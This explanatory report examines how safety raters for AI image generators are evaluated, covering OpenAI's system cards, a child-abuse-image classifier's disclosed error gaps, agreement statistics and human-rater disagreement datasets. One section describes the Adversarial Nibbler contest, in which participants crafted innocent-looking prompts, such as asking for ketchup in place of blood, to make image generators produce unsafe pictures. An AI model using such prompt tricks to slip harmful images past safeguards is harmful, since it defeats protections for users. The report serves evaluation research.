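None of the differences in the share of harmful images shown, whether improvements or setbacks, was statistically significant. The drop from 1.64% to 1.09% could be chance, and so could the rise for wrongdoing from 2.45% to 3.27% with Flare. If OpenAI used 245 prompts, which fits the percentages, that rise was from six images to eight. OpenAI says the new generators are generally "on par with or better than" Images 2.0 and notes that minor regressions are not significant. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't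 show that two generators are equally safe, especially with so few harmful images to count.

McNemar's test also assumes that every label is correct. In a short limitations section, OpenAI acknowledges that automated "policy labels may contain errors", but it doesn't estimate how many. Using the same grader for both generators helps only if the grader's errors affect both equally. If Sunburst draws wounds more realistically than Images 2.0 did, and the grader is more likely to flag realistic wounds, the comparison will make Sunburst look worse than it is.

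The September card gives more detail than the April one about categories and chance, but less about the ratings. OpenAI no longer gives the number of prompts, the separate results for the prompt check and the image check, or the number of judgments behind each label, so readers can't repeat the calculation of how often the two checks failed together.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the model. The Images 2.5 results don't automatically carry over, because OpenAI limits them to the models and safeguards it tested. Images 2.6 also makes animated GIFs, and a rater that sees only one frame of an animation can miss harm in the others. Speed also limits which raters are practical. Flare can now produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, and the general VLM that Song and colleagues tested would roughly triple that wait,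 because it took about 13 seconds to reason about one image.

### A classifier that people checked

OpenAI disclosed much more about a classifier it released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI announced it on November 16 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and published a model card the same day, with separate sections on offline tests, online tests and trials by partner companies (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier estimates how likely an image, including an AI-generated one, is to show abuse. Whether or not it is a VLM, its developers faced the same problem as anyone testing a model rater, and they used evidence that the image-generator cards lack.

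The offline tests used images from past cases, which OpenAI could work with through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The online test used images people had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, and that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse.

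The last two results are the same finding, because a tool that finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags has 1/0.52, or 1.9, times the precision. The comparison doesn't show how high that precision is. If 200 of every 1,000 images flagged by the old tool showed abuse, precision rose from 20% to 38%. If only ten did, it rose from 1% to about 2%, and reviewers would still spend nearly all their time on false alarms. The comparison doesn't establish sensitivity either, because both tools may have missed many other abusive images.

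Three partners tried the classifier on their own material, and Newsroom America gives a result from each:

- At fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was most confident.
- At the video-making service invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
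- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is sensitivity, for one kind of image.

Each of these figures measures something different, so they can't be averaged or ranked. However, the fal result provides a kind of evidence missing from the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, because people outside OpenAI judged whether the classifier's flags were correct.

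Human review is also a condition of using the classifier. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI approves only organizations that can review flagged images and report them to the national center. ROOST makes free online-safety software, including Coop, a review tool that worked with the classifier from launch. The requirement makes sense because a false alarm that nobody reviewed could lead to an innocent person being reported for a serious crime.

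### Uneven results, and praise for publishing them

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out a racial disparity in the results on the classifier's card. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

An overall score could easily hide a gap like this. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier flagged 88% of the rest, its overall sensitivity would still be about 85%. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 break down results by policy category at most, never by who appears in the pictures, so readers could not see a similar gap in the grader or the safeguards.

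Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the result means less protection for children in practice only if the test images resemble real cases, and that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but they also credit it for publishing the figures, because a gap has to be known before anyone can fix it. One of them, Camille François, works with ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, so their praise isn't entirely independent.

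According to ROOST, OpenAI also disclosed that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that the company had not tested it on video. OpenAI warns that precision can be very different on live uploads, and calls for shared, independent tests of such classifiers.

Other developers of these tools disclose less. ROOST describes OpenAI's model card as the first for any CSAM classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material and reports that most platforms that disclose their supplier use Google's Content Safety API or Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn. Buyers are few and switching is expensive, so suppliers have little to gain from publishing a rigorous analysis. The first company to publish one also risks criticism or liability for weaknesses that its competitors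 may share. As a result, nobody outside these companies can tell whether the 61.3% is typical or unusually bad.

Google has been more open about ShieldGemma 2, its general image rater, and has published the rater's test scores. Those scores describe how the rater performs on a test set, but they don't show how Google weighs automated ratings when it releases an image generator.

### Is there a number that decides a release?

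OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 report how the generators scored, but not what scores would have delayed their release. They give no maximum share of harmful images, minimum sensitivity for the safeguards, or minimum accuracy for the grader. OpenAI may well have such limits internally.

The closest thing to a published release criterion is a test for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, sets a "High" threshold for biological capability and another for cybersecurity capability. To test Images 2.5 against these thresholds, OpenAI reused questions written for language models and had the generators draw a picture containing their working and a final answer. It graded only the answer. Neither generator reached either threshold, but the card includes no scores and no numerical values for the thresholds. OpenAI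 still applied the stricter biological safeguards as a precaution.

A limit on harmful images would need to specify both the test and the number. Under a 1% limit, Images 2.0 would have passed on the April figures but failed on the September ones. Sunburst, at 1.09%, would also have failed, even though it scored better than the generator it replaced.

OpenAI's comparison with Images 2.0 suggests another possible rule, that a new generator must not be statistically significantly worse than the old one. Both Images 2.5 generators would pass it. But a developer could make this rule easier to pass by testing fewer prompts, because differences are less likely to reach significance in a smaller test.

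## How is agreement between raters measured?

The measured agreement between a grader's labels and those of policy raters depends heavily on the statistic used. The same two sets of labels can score 0.47 on one common statistic and 0.94 on another.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of images on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to compute and explain, but Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons not to compare it across studies. First, raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer labels to choose from. Two people who answer at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common. If two raters each give the same label to a random 95% of items and the other label to the rest,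 they will agree on 90.5% of them, so a measured agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For two raters who flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the images, chance agreement is the probability that both flag an image plus the probability that both pass it:

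$$p_e = f_1 f_2 + (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

### When harm is rare

Suppose two raters label two sets of 1,000 images and agree on 950 images in each set. Each rater flags 5% of the images in the first set and 50% in the second.

| | Each flags 5% | Each flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 25 | 475 |
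| Only the first rater flags | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second rater flags | 25 | 25 |
| Both pass | 925 | 475 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Suppose two raters agree on 95% of the images in each of two sets. In the first set, each rater labels 5% of the images harmful, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, and kappa is 0.045/0.095, or 0.47. In the second, each rater labels half the images harmful, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.45/0.5, or 0.90. Statisticians call this effect of prevalence on kappa the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

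The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For $Q$ categories, where $\pi_q$ is the average share of ratings in category $q$, the formula, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* sets out for a study of medical scans, is

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_\gamma}{1 - p_\gamma}, \qquad p_\gamma = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{q} \pi_q (1 - \pi_q)$$

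With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", AC1's chance term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of images flagged, and it can't exceed 0.5. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet argues that chance agreement should never be higher than 0.5, whereas kappa's chance term can reach 1. When each rater flags 5% of images and they agree on 95%, AC1's chance term is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.855/0.905, or 0.94.

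The second rater flagged only 25 of the 50 images that the first flagged, which should worry a developer who wants to know whether the raters agree about harmful images. The kappa of 0.47 reflects this disagreement much better than the AC1 of 0.94, which mostly reflects the 925 images that both raters passed.

AC1 can mislead badly here. If the second rater instead passed every image, and so caught no harmful ones, it would still agree with the first on 950 images. Kappa would correctly drop to zero, but AC1 would rise slightly, to 0.95.

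Kappa's weakness is that, like precision, it depends on how common harm is in the image set. Take the earlier example of a rater with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and compare its ratings with the reference labels as the number of harmful images among 1,000 changes:

| Truly harmful images | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
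| 100 | 94.5% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.95 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots similar curves and finds that the effect becomes evident once prevalence passes 60%. The effect also occurs when harm is rare. The same rater will therefore get a much higher kappa on a test set that is half harmful than on ordinary traffic. Kappas from two image sets are comparable only if harm is about equally common in both.

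Kappa is also less certain when harm is rare. In the example with 5% flagged, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.60, because only 75 of the 1,000 images were flagged by either rater. With 50% flagged, it runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. Adding harmful images to the test set narrows the interval but raises kappa. A developer who does this should publish the four counts used to calculate it, so that readers can compute any of these statistics.

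### Many raters, missing ratings and severity grades

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who both label every image. Labeling projects are rarely that tidy. Five people may share the work, some may skip images, and the policy may use severity grades. Krippendorff's alpha can deal with all of this. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole set. With two raters and two labels, the formula reduces to

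$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{d}{n_0 n_1}$$

where $d$ is the number of images on which the raters disagree, $n$ is the total number of ratings, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two people judge ten items and disagree on four. They give 14 ratings of one kind and 6 of the other, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4/84, or 0.095. Agreement of 60% turns out to be hardly better than chance.

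With more raters, alpha compares every pair of ratings that an image received. An image with $m$ ratings has more pairs than one with two, so each pair gets a weight of $1/(m-1)$, which makes every rating count once. Alpha leaves out an image with a single rating because there is nothing to compare it with. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate 12 items and skip 7 of the 48 possible ratings. Of the remaining 41, 40 count, and the other is the only rating its item received.

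AC1 also works with more than two raters. Observed agreement is then the share of rater pairs that agree on each image, averaged over all images, so a two-to-one split counts as one third. According to *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation*, Gwet's coefficient can also handle missing ratings.

| Statistic | Raters | Missing ratings | Ordered grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two | No | No |
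| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Only in a weighted version |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Through a related statistic, AC2 |

When grades are ordered, some disagreements are worse than others. Two people who call an image "moderately unsafe" and "highly unsafe" nearly agree, but plain kappa treats this like a disagreement between "generally safe" and "highly unsafe". Alpha can give larger gaps more weight. On Krippendorff's ratings by four people, alpha is 0.743 if the five labels are treated as unordered and 0.815 if treated as ranks. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people grade newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.48 with unordered labels and 0.76 with ordered ones, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

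The ordinal version has a drawback for images, however. It measures the distance between two grades $c$ and $k$ by how often raters used them and the grades in between:

$$\delta_{ck} = \sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}$$

Alpha then squares this distance. Suppose raters use Helff and colleagues' four grades 1,000 times: 700 "generally safe", 100 "barely safe", 120 "moderately unsafe" and 80 "highly unsafe". The distance between the two safe grades is 400, but the distance between "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe" is only 110. After squaring, a disagreement between the two safe grades counts about 13 times as heavily as one between "barely safe" and "moderately unsafe", even though only the second is about whether the image is safe.

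A developer can avoid this by choosing other distances, since alpha works with any sensible distance function. Weighted kappa allows the same choice for two raters. However, Artstein and Poesio warn that each choice gives a different score for the same ratings, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If the release test only counts safe and unsafe images, the developer can also compute alpha on those two labels as a simple safeguard.

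### Misses and false alarms

None of these statistics shows which way a rater errs. The same is true of F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Compare two raters on 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images missed | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless images flagged | 0 | 50 |
| Share of all images flagged | 6% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.72 |

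The lenient rater misses four times as many harmful images, and the strict rater flags more than twice as many images overall, yet their F1 scores are identical. This is because F1 adds the two kinds of error together. With $TP$ for harmful images that the rater flags, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms does not change the result. The same is true of kappa, because it treats neither rater as the correct one.

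Kappa can even increase when all the errors go in one direction. For example, a person and a model might both flag 300 of 1,000 images and both leave another 300 unflagged. If the model alone flags 200 of the remaining 400 and the person alone flags the other 200, kappa is 0.20. If the model alone flags all 400, kappa is 0.31, because the model now flags 70% of the images and the person 30%, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

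Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, because systematic disagreement is evidence of unreliability and should not raise the score. Artstein and Poesio find it less paradoxical, because they see kappa and alpha as measuring chance differently. Kappa uses each rater's own habits, while alpha uses the pooled ratings, as if any rater could have given them. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases here. Alpha's assumption seems the better fit when a developer wants to know whether a model can take a person's place, because the two are supposed to be interchangeable. But alpha doesn't show the direction of the errors either, so the developer also has to report sensitivity and specificity, or the counts.

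### What counts as good agreement?

The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch call these bands "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records by how likely the patient was to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 in New Orleans, with kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair".

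The bands also don't transfer to other statistics. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies them to both statistics. For the same diagnoses of personality disorders, one pair of raters gets a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects using the same labels for both because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. For the two image raters who each flagged 5%, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

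Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of its text-analysis software, relays his advice to aim for an alpha of 1, to treat data as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least 0.800, and to reject data if it is below 0.667. The guide adds that the right cut-off depends on how valid the results need to be. These cut-offs are also based on judgment, and are meant for people who label texts and other material for research.

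A measured alpha just above any cut-off may not be enough, because another sample of images could give a lower value. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate this risk by drawing 10,000 random samples from their newspaper ratings and recomputing alpha each time. The measured alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated about a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. They also dismiss the common test of whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because data can pass it and still be far too unreliable to use.

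### When people split

So far the comparison has used one answer per rater for each image. A majority-vote reference label also reduces a group of people to one answer, which discards information about how divided they were.

Suppose ten policy raters label two images. All ten flag the first as harmful and six flag the second, so the majority vote is "harmful" for both. A developer runs two models ten times on each image. One model flags both images every time. The other flags the first image every time and the second image six times. The first model agrees with the majority vote 100% of the time and the second model 80%, even though the second model matches the proportion of raters who flagged each image and the first model's answers don't show that the raters disagreed. If the developer also takes a majority vote of each model's answers, both models score 100%.

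An alternative is to compare the distributions of answers. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who flag image $i$ and $q_i$ the share of the model's answers that flag it. One simple measure is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i)^2$$

The first model scores 0.08 and the second scores 0, a perfect score. OpenAI already collects ten judgments per image from its grader, so it would mainly need several human ratings of each image to make this comparison.

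*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible causes of a split vote. Raters may disagree about the right answer, or each rater may think that both answers are reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. The paper calls the second situation rating indeterminacy.

Suppose four out of ten policy raters label the cooking-school poster with the bleeding hand "unsafe" and six label it "safe", but three of those six think "unsafe" would also be reasonable. If the form let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, seven would tick "unsafe". Guerdan and colleagues call the answers a rater ticks this way a response set. A developer who counts an image as harmful when at least half of the raters choose "unsafe" would classify the poster as harmless based on the single answers, but harmful based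 on the response sets.

When both answers seem reasonable, people may lean towards "safe" and a model towards "unsafe". They will then appear to disagree even though they see the image the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove in an earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, that forced answers alone cannot show whether this has happened, even if nobody makes a careless mistake. Adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, solves the problem for a yes-or-no question.

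That version also proposes two measures that are closer to what developers do with ratings. Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of people and of model answers that accept "unsafe" as reasonable, and $\tau$ is the share at which the developer counts an image as harmful. Decision consistency is the share of images on which people and model land on the same side of $\tau$. Estimation bias is the difference between the harm rates that result:

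$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[q_i \ge \tau] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike kappa and F1, $B$ shows whether a rater flags too many or too few images. If the reference labels in the earlier table came from people, $B$ would be −4 percentage points for the lenient rater and +4 for the strict one. A rater with ten misses and ten false alarms would have a $B$ of zero, because the errors cancel out.

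In the final version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Models chosen by their agreement with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The effect could be larger or smaller for VLMs that rate images.

Comparing distributions doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Another common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. In the earlier version's test on toxic comments, one order favored Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions matched people's on 61% of comments under one set of assumptions. The reverse order favored Mistral Small, which matched them on 6%.

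It is also unclear whether a model should reproduce a split between raters, since some policy raters may have misread the policy or clicked the wrong button. Reproducing those mistakes does not make a model better. Asking the same people to carefully rate the disputed images again would help separate mistakes from real disagreement.

The main practical drawback is the need to collect more human ratings. In simulations for the earlier version, decisions based on one person's rating per item differed from the whole population's on 30% of items, and going from one rating to three improved the choice of model more than any other change tested. Three ratings are still too few to measure how divided people are over a single image, since the share who flag it can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. Even with ten raters, a measured share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage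 points.

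## How much do people disagree about harmful images?

People disagree a great deal about some harmful images and hardly at all about others. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24 among 637 members of the public rating generated images that earlier raters had often disagreed about, but 0.91 among five police analysts grading child abuse images by severity. The two groups saw different images, answered different questions and had different training, all of which affect agreement.

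The low figure comes from DIVE, a dataset that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present in *Whose View of Safety?*. Interpreting the figure requires knowing where the images came from.

### A contest to fool image generators

DIVE's images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. One trick was to ask for something that looks like blood, such as ketchup or red wine. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs and labeled the harm they saw in each image (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*). Five policy raters, from a pool of 14 professionals trained in safety annotation, then judged each pair independently.

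The organizers mixed pairs with known answers into the work to check that the policy raters were paying attention. On average they got 92% of these images right. But they rarely saw stereotypes where participants had seen them:

| Type of harm | Pairs labeled by participants | Pairs labeled by at least one policy rater | Pairs labeled by at least three of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
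| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds and experiences shape what they consider a stereotype, and they think the policy raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. The contest's scoring may also have contributed. Participants earned points for each policy rater who agreed with them and lost nothing when a submission failed, so they had little reason to avoid submitting weak cases.

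The organizers had expected disagreement. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023) describes their original plan to publish every individual rating without setting a definitive line between "safe" and "unsafe". Those ratings later made DIVE possible.

### 637 people and 1,000 images

Rastogi and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs from the contest: 450 involving bias or hate, 300 sexually explicit and 250 violent. They recruited raters in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The raters fell into 30 groups of about 21 people, defined by two genders, three age ranges (18–27, 28–43, and 44 and over) and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings.

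Raters saw the prompt first and could skip the image. If they looked, they answered two main questions on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful): how harmful they found the image themselves, and how harmful other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure", for instance because they lacked the cultural background to judge. On average, raters thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves.

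Rastogi and colleagues found an overall inter-rater reliability of 0.24, using a measure taken from Krippendorff, who advises rejecting data that score below 0.667. On average, only about 15 of the 32 raters for each pair chose its most common score. Some of this disagreement is probably about how to use the scale, since two people who both find an image mildly offensive may score it 1 and 2.

### Why 0.24 does not describe ordinary images

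Rastogi and colleagues deliberately looked for images that divide people. Every pair already had six labels, the participant's "unsafe" and those of five policy raters. Within each combination of harm and topic, Rastogi and colleagues first took pairs with three "unsafe" labels out of six, then pairs with two, and left the pairs that everyone had called unsafe until last. This changed the mix of images considerably:

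| Policy raters who flagged the pair | All 5,219 contest pairs | The 1,000 DIVE pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| One | 8.6% | 22.8% |
| Two | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| Three | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Four | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| All five | 44.2% | 5.5% |

These counts are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. If "unsure" counts as not flagging, the policy raters' kappa is 0.79 on all the contest pairs and 0.29 on the DIVE pairs. Only the choice of images differs between the two cases, since the labels and policy are the same.

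The drop to 0.29 somewhat exaggerates how hard the DIVE images are. Some pairs got into DIVE because a policy rater made a mistake, so new policy raters labeling the same 1,000 pairs would probably agree a little more. The public's 0.24 doesn't have this particular problem because the public rated the pairs after they were selected.

The 0.79 figure also doesn't describe ordinary images, because each pair was submitted as unsafe by a contest participant. Most generated images are plainly harmless, and raters would agree on nearly all of them, though their kappa could still be low because harm is rare.

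### Which people saw more harm

Rastogi and colleagues compared groups by the probability that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women score higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters score higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Raters aged 18–27 score higher than those aged 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

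All of these differences are statistically significant, but the age difference is too small to matter. The largest gap is between Black and White raters, whose average scores for harm to themselves were 1.20 and 0.77, respectively. Groups differed less when they estimated how harmful other people would find an image.

People also disagreed a lot within each group. Reliability was 0.25 among women and 0.24 among men, 0.26 among Black raters and 0.27 among White raters. The most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity was Black raters aged 18–27, whose reliability was 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a crucial proxy for different viewpoints, and their data show real differences between groups. But knowing a person's gender, age and ethnicity would not help much to predict how they rate a particular image.

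Small average differences between groups can still change an image's label when a developer relies on only a few raters. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then checking whether each average crossed the threshold for "unsafe". The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs, about 6% of the 450, that the rest usually passed. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged. In each of the three types of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed. Age made little difference for sexual and violent images, though the youngest raters flagged more bias.

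### The public and policy raters

A majority of policy raters flagged 24% of the DIVE pairs. The public often saw harm in the rest, mainly in images involving bias. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25% of the images were judged safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the public. The gap was smaller for sexual and violent images, and some violent images bothered the policy raters more than the public.

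This 2024 paper preceded DIVE and reports an average reliability of 0.25. The two papers give identical average scores for each group, so they evidently describe the same experiment and don't independently confirm each other.

The 2024 paper also looks at pairs that the policy raters had unanimously rated "safe". White men aged 18–27 mostly gave these pairs low scores too, but South Asian women aged 44 and over often gave higher ones. These are striking examples from 30 small groups, each of which supplied only about one rating per pair, so they are weak evidence about the groups themselves. They do show that other raters can disagree with a unanimous vote by policy raters.

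The policy raters were applying safety guidelines, while the public was judging how harmful or offensive an image seemed, so the policy raters weren't necessarily wrong about these images. One member of the public objected to a picture of a secretary because "a secretary does not have to be a woman". A policy could easily permit that picture, and a policy rater would then be correct to pass it. If many people object to images that the policy permits, the developer may want to change the policy, because retraining the raters wouldn't help.

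It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from training. Rastogi and colleagues had no information about the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the two groups may also have differed in background.

### Small teams with narrow rules

Trained people who answer a narrow question usually agree much more. To choose an automatic classifier for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng and colleagues (2026) had two annotators independently label a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The annotators' kappa was 0.786, almost the same as the policy raters' 0.79 on the full set of contest pairs.

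Both annotators had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field and had judged unsafe images before. Their similar backgrounds may partly explain their agreement. Even so, if half of the 400 images were unsafe, a kappa of 0.786 means they disagreed on about 43. They settled these cases by discussion, and the final reference labels don't show which images they had disagreed on.

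Agreement is highest among people who rate harmful images professionally. Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021), in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, tested five analysts who find and grade child abuse images for a UK police force. The analysts independently sorted 99 images into three legal categories of severity, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. They agreed less about the children's ages. Their lowest and highest estimates for an image typically differed by four to five years, and for one image they differed by 14.

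The head of the unit had picked the test images from closed cases that ended in convictions, to cover a range of ages and severities. All five analysts treated essentially every image as illegal, so the 0.91 is weak evidence of how well they would agree on which images are illegal.

In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) had one experienced researcher and four police employees decide whether images from a single case were indecent. The employees didn't grade such images in their current jobs. Each pair of raters judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images and agreed on 87% to 95% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from only 0.39 to 0.73. The percentages were high because most of the images were harmless. Of the images that at least one person in a pair flagged as indecent, both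 flagged only 30% to 60%.

Experience may explain part of the difference between 0.91 and these lower figures, but the 2017 raters also had a harder task. The researchers later discussed 36 of the disputed images with the police employees, who had trouble judging the ages of children in puberty, shown in 15 of the images, and interpreting ambiguous settings, such as a beach. A developer's policy raters face the same kind of task, because they must find the harmful images among many others before grading them.

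### What is known about working moderators?

There seems to be no public figure for how often two moderators on a large platform give the same image the same label, whether or not the image is generated. Published audits cover other questions. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) relays an outside group's view that the company's audit of its review accuracy was well designed, "if executed as described", but that view includes no error rate. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, the accounting firm EY later examined whether the company had measured and reported its enforcement metrics correctly. Meta could count its removals correctly even if its moderators often disagreed about what to remove.

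European rules haven't filled this gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a template for platforms' transparency reports. The template lists "indicators of accuracy" together with automated moderation, and covers human moderators in a separate part on human resources.

The police analysts are therefore the closest available substitute for moderators. But they were five volunteers with no time limit, so they are a poor guide to thousands of moderators who work quickly, in many languages and under dozens of rules.

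### Why a reversal rate is not an agreement rate

Appeals are the main public evidence that moderation decisions can be wrong. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a decision with the platform and then with an outside body. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). *DSA appeals do they work*, a blog post about platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, reports that they reversed 39.1% of decided complaints. It adds that Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

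Outside reviewers disagree with platforms even more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the 2,907 disputes in which they could review the content. For content that platforms had removed as adult nudity or sexual activity, they overturned 48% of decisions (111 of 229).

These percentages cover only appealed removals, so they don't mean that moderators disagree a third or half of the time. Suppose a platform removes a million images, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but the platform has reversed only 0.6% of all its removals. The real share of mistakes can't be calculated from the appeals. It could be higher than 0.6%, because many people don't bother to appeal and nobody has rechecked the other 980,000 images.

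The second decision isn't independent of the first either. The new reviewer may know what the first one decided and may have an explanation from the user. In many cases an automated system made the first decision, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that two people disagreed. Appeals Centre Europe decided another 7,378 disputes for the user by default, without judging the content, because platforms did not supply it. Including those cases would raise its overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

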